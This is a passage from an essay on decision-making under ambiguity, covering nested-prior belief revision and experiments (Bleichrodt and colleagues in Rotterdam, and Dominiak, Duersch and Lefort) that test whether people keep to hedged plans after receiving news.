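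In this theory, the agent has several nested sets of priors. The smallest set contains its most precise beliefs, which it holds with the least confidence. Larger sets represent less precise beliefs, which it holds with more confidence. After an event E, the agent keeps from each set only the priors that gave E at least a certain probability, and conditions those on E. This threshold is lower for larger sets. If no prior in a set meets its threshold, the agent drops the beliefs specific to that set and relies on the next larger one.

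Suppose the investor's smallest set contains one model of the market with one choice of parameters. The middle set allows other models with the same parameters, and the largest allows the parameters to vary too. The thresholds for the three sets are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. If a crash occurs and the favoured model had given it a probability below 0.05, the investor gives up that model, but keeps the parameters as long as some other model in the middle set had given the crash a probability of at least 0.01. An investor with more confidence in the model than in the parameters would give up the parameters before the model.

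After a revision like this, the agent has much less reason to follow the old plan. Any offset the investor computed from the discarded model averages payoffs under probabilities the investor no longer believes. But this exception should be narrow, because otherwise an agent could excuse any reversal by announcing that it had changed its model. The exception should not apply if the agent's prior set included the alternative models when it made the plan, since the plan then already took the crash into account.

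### What people do

Experiments on the two principles use problems in which a hedge disappears when news arrives. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested 157 subjects at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2018. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each group had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow. Another participant had secretly chosen the split between blue and yellow, which was the same in both groups.

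The subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of €10. Someone who named blue for odd and yellow for even had 67 winning cards out of 200, whatever the split. Someone who named red for both had 66. The subjects then heard whether the card was odd or even, and chose a colour again. Red now had 33 winning cards out of 100, while blue and yellow each had an unknown number. A person who dislikes unknown odds should therefore plan to hedge with blue and yellow, but may want to switch to red after hearing the news.

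Bleichrodt and colleagues tested dynamic consistency by comparing each subject's choice after the news with the earlier plan. They tested consequentialism by comparing that choice with a bet that had no earlier stage, on a separate bag of 100 cards, also with 33 red ones. They used other bets on that bag to measure each subject's attitude toward unknown odds.

| Subjects | Number | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
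|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to unknown odds | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |
| All, including 12 who sought unknown odds and 28 with mixed choices | 157 | 34% | 27% |

The clearest evidence comes from the 22 subjects who disliked unknown odds and began with the hedge. After the news, 17 of them switched to red and four kept to their plan. Among neutral subjects who began with the hedge, only 10% switched to red.

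The figures in the table probably make people look more consistent than they are. Forty-three subjects chose red for both odd and even cards, although the hedge had one more winning card. They could then stay with red after the news without contradicting their plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues think many of them took a mental shortcut, because it is much easier to see that red has known odds than to see that blue and yellow together do. If these choices don't count as consistent, violations of dynamic consistency rise to 61% overall and 82% among those averse to unknown odds.

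Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort had found a similar pattern in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (2012). They asked subjects to imagine receiving partial information, whereas the Rotterdam subjects actually received it. To distinguish aversion from neutrality, they relied on subjects' stated strength of preference, while in Rotterdam choosing known odds cost the equivalent of about five cents. Despite these differences, 27% of subjects in the earlier experiment violated consequentialism, the same share as in Rotterdam. About 68% violated dynamic consistency, and among those averse to unknown odds, more than 85% did. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) reports a further experiment on the same dilemma.

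The Rotterdam subjects did not know they would choose again after the news. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have foreseen their change of mind and planned around it, or resolved to keep their first choice. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest telling subjects about the second choice in advance to find out. Each subject also learned about only one kind of card, so the test of consistency assumes that the subject would have behaved similarly after the other news. The stakes were small, although the choices did not look random.

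Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that a theory meant to describe people should give up dynamic consistency before consequentialism. Siniscalchi, who finds the abstract debate hard to settle, also hopes that experiments will guide how theories develop. But data on what people choose do not settle what is rational. For example, more than a quarter of the Rotterdam subjects preferred 66 winning cards to 67, but this is no reason to think that fewer winning cards are better. It would be more informative to show people who switched to red how their two choices conflict, and then ask which one they would change.
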